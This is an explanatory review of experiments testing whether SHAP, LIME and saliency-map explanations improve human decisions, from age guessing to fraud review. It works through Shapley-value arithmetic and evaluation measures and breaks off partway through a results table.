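# Feature-contribution explanations in human decisions: why users ignore them and what would make them useful

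## What feature-contribution explanations are and how their usefulness is measured

A feature-contribution explanation lists the inputs that a predictive model used for one case, with a signed number showing how far each one pushed the prediction up or down. Specialists call the inputs features, and many call the list a feature attribution. Researchers developed these lists because the most accurate models are often too complicated to read directly. They intended them for people such as doctors and fraud analysts, who see the prediction but make the decision themselves. Experiments have since found, troublingly often, that people who already see the prediction decide no better when they also get the list. Researchers disagree about why this happens and what would change it.

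Take a fraud analyst at an online shop who is reviewing one card payment. Her screen shows the order, a risk score of 0.40 from the company's model, and a breakdown of that score:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 |
| Card country mismatch | +0.18 |
| New account | +0.10 |
| Amount | +0.04 |
| Matching addresses | −0.07 |
| Risk score | 0.40 |

The baseline is typically the model's average output, or its output for a chosen reference case, according to *The Explanation Game* (2019). The breakdown therefore describes the model. The model's average output is 0.15, and its output for this payment was 0.40. The extra 0.25 is the net result of a large increase from the card country, smaller increases from the new account and the amount, and a decrease from the matching addresses. The breakdown doesn't show whether 0.40 is the right score, which the analyst has to worry about when she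 decides whether to let the payment through, block it, or pass it to a senior colleague. This is a model-in-the-loop decision, meaning one that a person makes after seeing a model's prediction for the case.

The example resembles a real case. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a merchant whose model scores every payment from 0 to 1000. The system approves payments below 500 and refuses those above 617, and analysts review most of the rest. In the experiment, analysts saw the six features with the largest contributions, shown in red if they raised the fraud score and in green if they lowered it. Analysts in such a job mostly see the payments the model is least sure about. A person can probably add the most there, but the lists of features may also be less clear-cut.

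### Shapley values and SHAP

In most models, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so splitting a score among features requires a rule.

Suppose a model has only two features, A and B. It gives 0.15 when neither is known, 0.25 when only A is known, 0.20 when only B is known, and 0.50 when both are. Add A first and it raises the output by 0.10. Add it after B and it raises the output by 0.30, from 0.20 to 0.50. Lloyd Shapley's rule, which he proposed in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game, is to average over the possible orders:

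- A: (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20
- B: (0.05 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.15

The two contributions sum to 0.35, which is exactly the rise from 0.15 to 0.50. With n features the rule becomes

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The last bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i; with two features it is one half each time. The example also contains something that a reader of the finished list would never learn. Alone, A adds 0.10 and B adds 0.05, so 0.20 of the 0.35 comes from the two together, and the rule has quietly given half of that to each.

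Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the SHAP method on this rule. They define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features. Few models can run with missing inputs, so software estimates that expectation, commonly by filling the gaps with values from other cases as if the features were independent. Exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible, since 20 features already make more than a million sets, so practical versions estimate the SHAP values by regression or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

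Lundberg and Lee justify using Shapley values with a uniqueness proof. Shapley values are the only contributions that do all three of the following: add up to the prediction, give nothing to a missing feature, and never shrink for a feature when the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before. The proof assumes a fixed way of treating unknown features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice of treatment as consequential, and this choice raises one of several doubts about what the values mean.

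Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP values match human intuition. They told crowd workers that a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither, then asked how much of the 2 to attribute to each symptom. Shapley's rule averages a symptom's effect when it is added first (+5) and when it is added second (−3), so each symptom gets 1. People's answers agreed better with SHAP than with two rival methods. This is decent evidence that people find SHAP's division natural, but participants didn't use it to make any decisions.

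### LIME and saliency maps

LIME, a year older than SHAP, starts from a different idea. However tangled a model is overall, a simple one may imitate it well enough in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the case as a row of parts that are present or absent, such as the words of a document or the patches of an image.
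2. Make thousands of variants by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original case.
5. Pick a small number of parts, perhaps ten, and fit a linear model to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

With 5,000 variants, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models they had limited to ten features per case, where they knew which features mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of them. The fit can still be poor where the model is highly nonlinear near the case. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME's weights need not add up to the prediction, so a column that sums exactly to 0.40, like the analyst's, is more likely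 to come from SHAP.

Listing each feature's contribution is impractical for images, because the features are pixels. A saliency map instead shows the contributions as highlights on the picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced a version in which a pixel's brightness depends on how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would move the model's score for a class such as "dog". One backward pass through the network computes all the values. The map shows only the size of each value, not its sign, so a viewer can see where the model is sensitive but cannot tell evidence for the dog from evidence against it. LIME can also make a map, by highlighting whole patches of the image.

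### What people hope to gain

Ribeiro and colleagues used the example of a doctor to illustrate how they hoped explanations would help. A model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor compares these reasons with what she knows about flu, including things the model doesn't capture, and accepts or rejects the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues give a fuller list of possible benefits, grouped by audience. Four of them apply to the person at the fraud desk.

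The list might help her catch a model error. The standard example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had routinely given them more intensive care, which the model had no record of. A doctor who saw asthma listed as lowering the risk would suspect a mistake. The list might also save her some searching, since a payment comes with addresses, device details and card history, and the list could point her to the card country. It might suggest what to do next, because a new account and a foreign card call for different checks. And it might help the company justify a refusal to a customer who suspects the decision was based on wrong data and wants to contest it.

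An experiment that scores only whether verdicts are right or wrong can detect the benefit of catching errors and some of the benefit of directing attention. It would miss the benefit of a list that made refusals easier to explain without changing any verdicts.

Developers are another audience, and much of the early evidence for the lists concerns people doing a developer's job. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers, and its accuracy on fresh web pages was only 57.3%. In their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning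 course ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's highlights, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no control group that looked again without the highlights, so some of the change may come from the second look, although that alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 12 to 25.

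A developer looks for a fault that recurs across many cases, can spend hours on it, and fixes it by changing the model. The analyst, by contrast, has about a minute to judge a single payment and cannot change the model, whose crudest faults were presumably fixed before it was deployed. If an entry in the explanation looks suspicious, she can only override the score, and the success of the husky example gives little reason to expect that she will do so at the right times.

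### Measures of a good decision

Accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, is the most common measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 16 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. About 15% of the payments in Amarasinghe and colleagues' review band were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved every payment would be about 85% accurate but catch no fraud.

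They therefore also measured percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. After talking to the analysts and looking at past transactions, they estimated that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the payment. They put the cost of wrongly blocking a customer at 0.8 times the payment's value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. If we treat the score as an accurate probability and ignore escalation, approving the payment with a score of 0.40 loses 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 times its value on average, while blocking it loses 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48. Blocking remains the better choice until the risk falls below about 0.21. The score and the costs are therefore enough to justify blocking, and the list of feature contributions can improve on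 that decision only if it gives the analyst good reason to think the true risk is about half the model's score.

Decision time matters to employers in its own right, but it is an ambiguous sign of how people use a list of feature contributions. They may spend the extra seconds weighing the entries or just getting past them.

Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers track both because accuracy can hide them. Here is an invented experiment with 100 payments, on 80 of which the model is right:

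| | Score only | Score and list |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected (of 80) | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 78 |

Accuracy has not changed, but the analysts with the list agree with the model more often whether it is right or wrong, which helps on some payments and hurts on others. They trust it more without being better at telling good advice from bad. Real data can look similar. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied explanations written in ordinary sentences rather than feature contributions. The explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

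This split still doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because an analyst who ends up agreeing with the model may have thought the same all along. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore had people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then measure how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed these two measures in 2023, calling them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The two-answer design is somewhat less realistic, because the analysts at the merchant see the score together with the payment and never give an answer beforehand.

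When the answer is a number, the usual measure of movement is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the analyst first estimates the risk at 0.20, sees the model's 0.40 and settles on 0.25, the weight is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way to the model's estimate. Switching to the model's estimate gives a weight of 1, and averaging the two estimates gives 0.5. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) adopted the measure because a final estimate can be close to the model's for different reasons. A colleague who moves from 0.36 to 0.37 ends much closer to 0.40 than the analyst does because he mostly agreed with the model already, but his weight is also 0.25.

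The ratio is unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the advice is 0.40, for example, moving from 0.39 to 0.41 gives a weight of 2. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns of this instability and of negative values, which arise when people move away from the advice. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes. A high weight is not necessarily good, because the advice may be bad.

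Human-AI synergy is the hardest standard to meet, because the person and the model together must beat whichever of them does better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguished it from human augmentation, which requires only that the pair beat the person alone. Suppose the analysts in the invented experiment would get 70 payments right without help. Their 78 with the model is then augmentation but not synergy, because the model alone gets 80. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found augmentation without synergy on average for generative AI, as the 2024 paper had for mostly older systems.

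Some user studies measure none of this and give people a proxy task in place of the real decision. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, showed 46 technically trained participants either SHAP or LIME explanations of a model that sorted Boston homes into price classes. They tested how well participants could interpret the contributions and guess the model's next prediction. In a trial run, people had read their own ideas about crime rates into the charts, so the researchers relabelled the features F1 to F5. This was sensible for testing whether people can read a chart, but it removed the outside knowledge that an analyst or a doctor is supposed to bring. Success at guessing a model's output also turns out to be a poor guide to success at real decisions.

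### Why a study needs a prediction-only condition

Most of a decision aid's benefit may come from the prediction itself. To measure what the list adds, a study needs a prediction-only condition, in which a group sees the prediction without an explanation. In the invented experiment, unaided analysts got 70 payments right, and analysts with the score got 78 right whether or not they also saw the list. Without the prediction-only group, a researcher would report that explained predictions improve decisions by eight points, and readers would wrongly credit the explanation.

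Some published studies don't test explanations against the model's scores alone. In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues tested a system with SHAP explanations that warned anaesthesiologists of low blood oxygen during surgery. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept the results as compelling evidence that such a system can help, but object that no group saw only the model's scores, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of the explanations. Pooled data can have a milder version of this problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from generative AI in experiments where it gave an explanation. They measured this gain against people working alone, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways, so they call such comparisons exploratory.

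In their own experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues showed people the payment data alone, then the data with the score, then both with an explanation from one of three methods. They also added two kinds of placebo explanation. One showed features drawn at random from the model's inputs, and the other showed true but irrelevant facts, such as the last digit of the card number. Both used random colours. They included placebos because any explanation on the screen might make people slow down and think, or feel reassured, whatever it contains. If real contributions improve on the data and score alone but do no better than the placebos, the improvement didn't come from their content.

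When analysts who are given the explanation perform no differently from the prediction-only group, the result is hard to interpret. They may never have looked at the list, or they may have read it and set it aside. They may have misread it in both directions, so that the errors cancelled out. Or seeing any reasons at all may have made them trust the score more, as in the table above, with gains on some payments offsetting losses on others. People describe all of these as ignoring the explanation. Splitting the results by whether the model was right can reveal the increased trust, but telling the other causes apart requires evidence about what the analysts looked at and how they interpreted it.

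## Online experiments with lay participants

Much of the evidence on whether these explanations improve decisions comes from people with no special training, recruited through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They earn a few dollars for a session of ten minutes to half an hour, so researchers can afford to test hundreds of people on several versions of the same task, including one that shows only the model's prediction.

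### Guessing ages from photographs

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. People and models are both moderately good at this and often disagree, so people can benefit from knowing when to trust the model. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model had been more accurate than earlier human guessers on half of them and less accurate on the other half. They offered the top performers double pay.

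Some participants saw only the photograph, and others also saw the model's prediction. Three more groups saw the prediction with a saliency map:

- The good map came from the model that made the prediction. Its highlights fell mainly around the eyes and on lines in the face.
- The spurious map came from a second model. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose backgrounds they brightened or darkened according to the person's age, so its highlights often strayed onto the background.
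- The random map had nothing to do with the photograph and highlighted patches near its edge.

All the predictions came from the same good model, so the groups differed only in the map.

Chu's team also tested whether a change of framing could do as much as an explanation, using three groups that saw no map. The first group guessed before seeing the prediction and then revised their guess. The second got the prediction from "Pat", a cartoon robot described in the instructions as an imperfect teammate. The third saw the model's three most likely ages as a range, such as 27–29, with a note that a wider range meant more uncertainty.

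| What participants saw | Mean error (years) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and good map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction after a first guess | 8.5 |
| Prediction from "Pat" | 8.0 |
| Prediction as a range | 8.0 |
| Good map without the prediction | 9.7 |

The prediction cut the average error by 1.6 years. Adding the good map cut it by another 0.4 years, but so did Pat's name and picture, which gave no information about the face or the model. The good map's advantage over the prediction alone was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the three kinds of map.

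The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between groups, but it could easily have missed a true gain of 0.4 years, which would be a quarter of the gain from the prediction. Two extra groups give some idea of the noise. When Chu and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the model was, people with random maps were off by 8.0 years, the same as people with good maps. The results make it unlikely that a map helps nearly as much as the prediction does, though they don't rule out a smaller benefit from good maps.

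The maps didn't protect people from the model's mistakes either. Where people tended to be accurate and the model was not, seeing the prediction made their guesses 1.1 years worse, with or without a good map. People shown spurious or random maps ended up about half a year further from the model's prediction than people shown no map. That would fit bad maps making people trust the model less, but this difference was also within chance.

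After the task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. The good maps scored 5.37, the spurious maps 5.05 and the random maps 4.71. Alarmingly, even the random maps scored well above the middle of the scale, but the question combined two things, and participants may have found a random map easy to understand without finding it reasonable.

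Participants' comments suggest that many had looked at the maps and noticed the problem. One wrote that the model did a poor job of recognising faces but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This person judged the prediction by whether it seemed plausible for the face and made little use of the map. Others, who had good maps, reported studying the highlighted wrinkles but found nothing in them that improved their guesses.

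These results apply only partly to lists of features. Chu and colleagues used maps without plus or minus signs, and participants already knew that wrinkles matter. The fraud analyst's list gives a direction and an amount for a handful of named facts, some of which she may have overlooked, so she could learn more from it than someone looking at a face learns from a map. But people given a list could easily still judge a prediction by its plausibility.

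### Toxic comments, incomes and apartment prices

Feature contributions are easier to interpret for words than for pixels, but they haven't produced clearly better results. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, had people predict whether others would generally consider a social media post toxic, with advice from an unreliable model. Adding feature contributions didn't significantly affect people's accuracy or how often they agreed with the model, but it somewhat changed the pattern of their mistakes and made the task less mentally taxing. A moderator who reads posts all day might value the reduced effort even without a gain in accuracy, though it could also mean that people were thinking less about each post.

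Tables of personal data are closer to what the fraud analyst sees. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 300 Mechanical Turk workers. Half used census data to judge whether a person had a high income, and half used court data to judge whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each worker judged 50 cases after ten practice cases, and was told the right answer after each one. A third worked without a model, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation.

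The explanations were anchors, which are rules about a few features that are enough to settle the model's prediction. For example, if a person is married and has a degree, the model might predict a high income almost regardless of the other features. Like a list of contributions, an anchor shows a few important features, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

On the income task, where the model was right about 84% of the time, people who saw its predictions did significantly better than people who didn't. Adding the anchor made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, the model was right only 69% of the time and unaided people 63.7%, which left little room for improvement, and neither the prediction nor the explanation helped significantly. People followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot bad advice, but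 the anchors didn't detectably improve it. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw the model's predictions were more accurate than the model on their own 50 cases, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanation.

The anchors also didn't noticeably slow people down. Perhaps many participants skipped them, or read the rule instead of the rest of the table.

People may have little to add when a model is far more accurate than they are, so in 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, including judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission test questions. People working with the model did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong.

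Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research found a different kind of harm. Their paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, first posted in 2018 and published in 2021, reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and those given a model all saw the same predictions. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Some participants saw the coefficients, such as the amount the model added for each bathroom, and others saw only the prediction. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or all eight.

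Multiplying a coefficient by the apartment's value for that feature gives roughly what a feature-contribution explanation would show, so the display closely resembles the analyst's list. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what price it would predict for an apartment. They did not follow its predictions any more closely than the others did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who saw only the predictions.

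The researchers hadn't expected this result and ran the later experiments to find out why it happened. They got the same result when they scaled the prices down to typical American levels. When they asked people for an estimate before showing them the model, people with the coefficients corrected the errors better than they had in the earlier experiments. When they added a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. An analyst studying the breakdown of a fraud score could miss an odd delivery address in the same way.

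### When people do use the explanation

People can change how they make decisions without becoming any more accurate. To detect such a change, researchers have to measure what people base their decisions on. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, did this with an investment game and 607 participants from Prolific. (The version that Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) published in a journal adds a study of property professionals.)

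Each participant had 10 units of money and could keep them or invest them with a borrower. Participants who invested ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if the borrower didn't. Investing was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of repayment was above one half. Participants saw ten facts about each borrower, including gender, patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. The borrowers were real people who had made their repayment decisions in an earlier study.

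Participants first made investment decisions about ten borrowers on their own. They then made 20 more decisions with a model that predicted whether the borrower would repay. For 301 of the participants, the prediction came with LIME explanations, drawn as red and green bars. Finally, participants decided again about the original ten borrowers, without the model. They never learned how their investments had turned out.

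Participants who saw the bars did not ignore them. The researchers used regression to estimate how strongly each fact influenced the decision to invest, and compared how this changed in the two groups. The bars showed competitiveness as the most important trait and as lowering the predicted chance of repayment. Its influence rose by 7.9 percentage points per standard deviation more among people who saw the bars than among those who saw only the prediction. The influence of gender and patience, which the bars also showed as important, rose by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The influence of agreeableness, which mattered little to the model, fell by 4.7 points.

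People with explanations also overrode more of the model's predictions (27.8%, compared with 22.6% in the prediction-only group), although both groups thought it was about equally accurate. The model was right for about 70% of these borrowers. Since there were only two options, 100 extra overrides made at random would spoil about 70 correct decisions and fix about 30 wrong ones. The extra overrides improve decisions overall only if more than half of them fall on the model's mistakes, and a measure of how people weigh traits can't show whether they did.

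When the model was gone, people who had seen the bars still gave extra weight to competitiveness, patience and gender. But agreeableness, which they had discounted in line with the model while it was in front of them, went back to being one of the strongest influences on their decisions. The lasting changes appeared mainly among people who thought the model was at least 75% accurate. Bauer and colleagues attribute the return of agreeableness to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the shift itself. If it is right, the people who most valued agreeableness at the start should have been the most resistant to giving it less weight. The data point in that direction, but the result isn't statistically significant.

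These explanations help when they draw attention to a predictive fact that the person had underrated, but do harm when they strengthen a belief that was already wrong or unfair. Explanations from a model that was wrong three times in ten made participants more reluctant to invest with men. Bauer and colleagues worry about a police officer who reads that a neighbourhood's ethnic makeup is strong evidence that a crime will happen there. The officer could become more prejudiced and carry that prejudice into decisions made without the model.

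### Why proxy tasks and stated preferences mislead

In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at guessing the model's output made no better use of its predictions. This is a problem for the many studies that use such guessing as a proxy task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that proxy tasks force people to pay attention to the explanation. A person making a real decision can choose how much attention to give it, and may give it very little because thinking takes effort.

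They tested this by using the same 24 photographs of meals in a proxy task and a real decision. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal, and it was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four other meals that the system classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and guessed what the system would answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's answer with explanations of both types, 19 saw only the answer, and 18 had no help.

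In the proxy task, people correctly guessed the system's decision 64% of the time with either type of explanation, and 62% said they would prefer the system that showed examples. In the real task, 63% preferred the system that listed ingredients, and people also trusted it more and rated it more helpful. But when the system was wrong, people reached the right answer 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the examples. The guessing scores therefore did not predict which type would better help people catch errors, and most people who had made real decisions preferred the type that helped less.

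The same experiment provides some of the best evidence in favour of explanations. Accuracy in the real task was 46% without help, 68% with the system's answer, and 74% with the answer and an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues report the improvement from 68% to 74% as significant. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test seems to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, and only 19 of those people were in the group that saw the answer alone. However, the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

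If the gain is real, it may be because people could check these explanations for themselves. One ingredient list named avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets, and anyone could see the mistake by looking at the photograph. An analyst has no similar way to check whether +0.18 is the right contribution for a card country mismatch. Alufaisan and colleagues similarly suggested that the data may have to be highly intuitive for an explanation to help, noting that explanations had helped in experiments on food photographs and hotel reviews but not in several that used tables of variables.

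### Correct and incorrect explanations

Much technical work on explanations tries to make them describe the model more correctly. A proxy task can reasonably test whether this helps people, since someone who can't predict a model from its explanations in a simple setting is unlikely to make better decisions with them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using 200 Prolific users who had at least a bachelor's degree.

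Participants saw a wiggly line and predicted whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. The researchers generated each line at random, then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. Other peaks and valleys of about the same size occurred by chance, so participants couldn't tell which one counted just by looking. A heatmap highlighted part of the line as important. In the fully correct version, the highlight covered the stretch that determined the class. In the other versions, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlight covered that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted 20 more without seeing the answers, where guessing would get 50% right on average.

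| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct. At 70%, accuracy was already so close to guessing that reducing correctness further made little difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The best estimate is a loss of 6.6 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a small gain. Baer and colleagues think existing explanation methods could plausibly differ from one another by this much, so a more conclusive comparison would be useful.

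The 51 people who had perfect heatmaps were sharply split, which the averages don't show. Twenty-three of them predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly, while many of the rest did little better than guess. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Some people seem to have looked only at the colours. Across the whole experiment, 23 people described the AI's rule only in terms of the highlighting and didn't mention the line underneath. Even among those who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, only about half could state the rule.

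Participants' sense of understanding again did not reliably reflect how well they understood the AI. Of those shown the least correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole performed barely better than chance.

These results look inconsistent with the age-guessing experiment, where even random maps did little damage. The difference is probably due to what other information people had. Someone guessing an age can see the face and the model's prediction, and can do reasonably well while ignoring a bad map. Baer and colleagues deliberately removed every source of help except the heatmap. Most decisions made with a model's help are more like guessing an age, so a more correct explanation may make little difference to them even if people would understand it better. Baer and colleagues also had no group without a heatmap, so their experiment can't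 show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or were merely useless.

### What paid online participants can show

People who earn a few dollars for a short task may not try very hard, so researchers screen them. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 28 of their 313 recruits for failing questions such as what colour the sky is, and Baer and colleagues turned away anyone who failed a comprehension check twice. The apartment researchers recruited only workers with approval ratings above 97%, and they cite several studies in which workers with good reputations were about as attentive and honest as people from university pools and commercial panels.

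Careless participants would reduce the differences between groups and could hide the benefit of a useful explanation. But carelessness can't fully explain the results, because the same participants often benefited greatly from the prediction, which raised their accuracy from 46% to 68% in the food experiment. They were paying enough attention to use simple advice, but perhaps not enough to use complicated advice, which takes more work for less benefit. People guessing ages, for example, spent about six seconds on each face.

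Online experiments are good at isolating the effect of how a model's output is presented. Researchers can assign people at random, give everyone the same cases and predictions, and change only the explanation. The harm from showing a model's coefficients appeared again with a different set of prices, which made it hard to dismiss as chance. Results from lay participants also matter in their own right, because members of the public use models and live with the consequences.

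These participants mostly lack knowledge that the model doesn't have, such as a doctor's knowledge of how hospitals treat patients with asthma. Someone judging a stranger's income from census data has little to compare the explanation with. In the investment game, the researchers told participants that the model had only the same ten facts they did. A null result in such a task is weak evidence about how explanations would affect a doctor or a fraud analyst.

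A single short session also can't show the effects of practice. Chu and colleagues concede that extensive training might have changed their results, but they cite earlier work on another task, where training people to read saliency maps did not improve their performance when they also saw the predictions. An analyst who sees the same kind of breakdown hundreds of times a week might learn which entries deserve a second look, or she might learn that she can do her job without reading the breakdowns.

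## Experiments with professionals on their own tasks

Professionals have knowledge that a model lacks, so they should be better than online participants at noticing when the reasons for its predictions are wrong. Few experiments have tested this on real cases with a prediction-only condition. Two of these experiments used card payments from the merchant described earlier.

### Two fraud experiments with the same merchant

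In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts review past payments for fraud. The analysts saw only the payment data for 200 payments, and the data plus a model's score for another 200. For three more sets of 300 payments, they saw the data, the score and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method designed for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed six features. The researchers selected equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, so guessing would be right half the time.

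The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score, and 56.5% to 59.7% with an explanation, depending on the method. The improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, and the analysts were no more accurate with any of the explanations than with the data alone. They took about 60 seconds per payment with the data alone, 45 with the score, and 43 to 50 with an explanation.

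The three methods also often listed different features for the same score. On average, SHAP and LIME shared 41% of their listed features, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. One feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations. A feature listed for almost every payment gives analysts little information about any particular payment, which may be why they rated LIME worst at helping them decide faster.

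In 2022 Amarasinghe and colleagues, whose team included several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, and measured mistakes by their cost to the merchant. They also used 500 payments per condition and added the two placebo explanations, one based on random features and the other on irrelevant facts.

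The fraud rate can change which display looks best. In the 2022 experiment, analysts who saw only the score caught 49% of frauds and wrongly blocked 12% of legitimate payments. With LIME, they caught 39% and wrongly blocked 8%. At the real fraud rate, analysts were slightly more accurate with LIME (83.2%) than with the score alone (82.2%). If half the payments had been fraudulent, the same error rates would have made them more accurate with the score alone (about 69%) than with LIME (about 65%).

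This doesn't fully explain why the two experiments disagree. At a 15% fraud rate, the error rates from 2021 would still give about 72% accuracy with the score and 80% with SHAP. The analysts may have behaved differently when half the cases they saw were fraudulent, or the 2021 result may have been partly chance.

### Percent dollar regret

With Amarasinghe and colleagues' estimated costs for the two kinds of mistake, percent dollar regret is

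100 × [3 × (value of frauds approved) + 0.8 × (value of legitimate payments blocked)] / [4 × (value of all legitimate payments)]

The 4 includes the sale and the expected future business. Blocking a fraud earns nothing, so the denominator is what perfect decisions would earn.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. Approving everything would lose 15 × $300 = $4,500, a regret of 13.2% of that amount. An analyst who missed 8 frauds and blocked 10 legitimate customers would lose $2,400 + $800 = $3,200, or 9.4%. Careless and competent work therefore differ by only a few percentage points, so an improvement of one point is worthwhile.

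Amarasinghe and colleagues counted escalated payments as correct, because a senior analyst would probably get them right, but added ten minutes to the decision time for each one. These were the results:

| What analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per case | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
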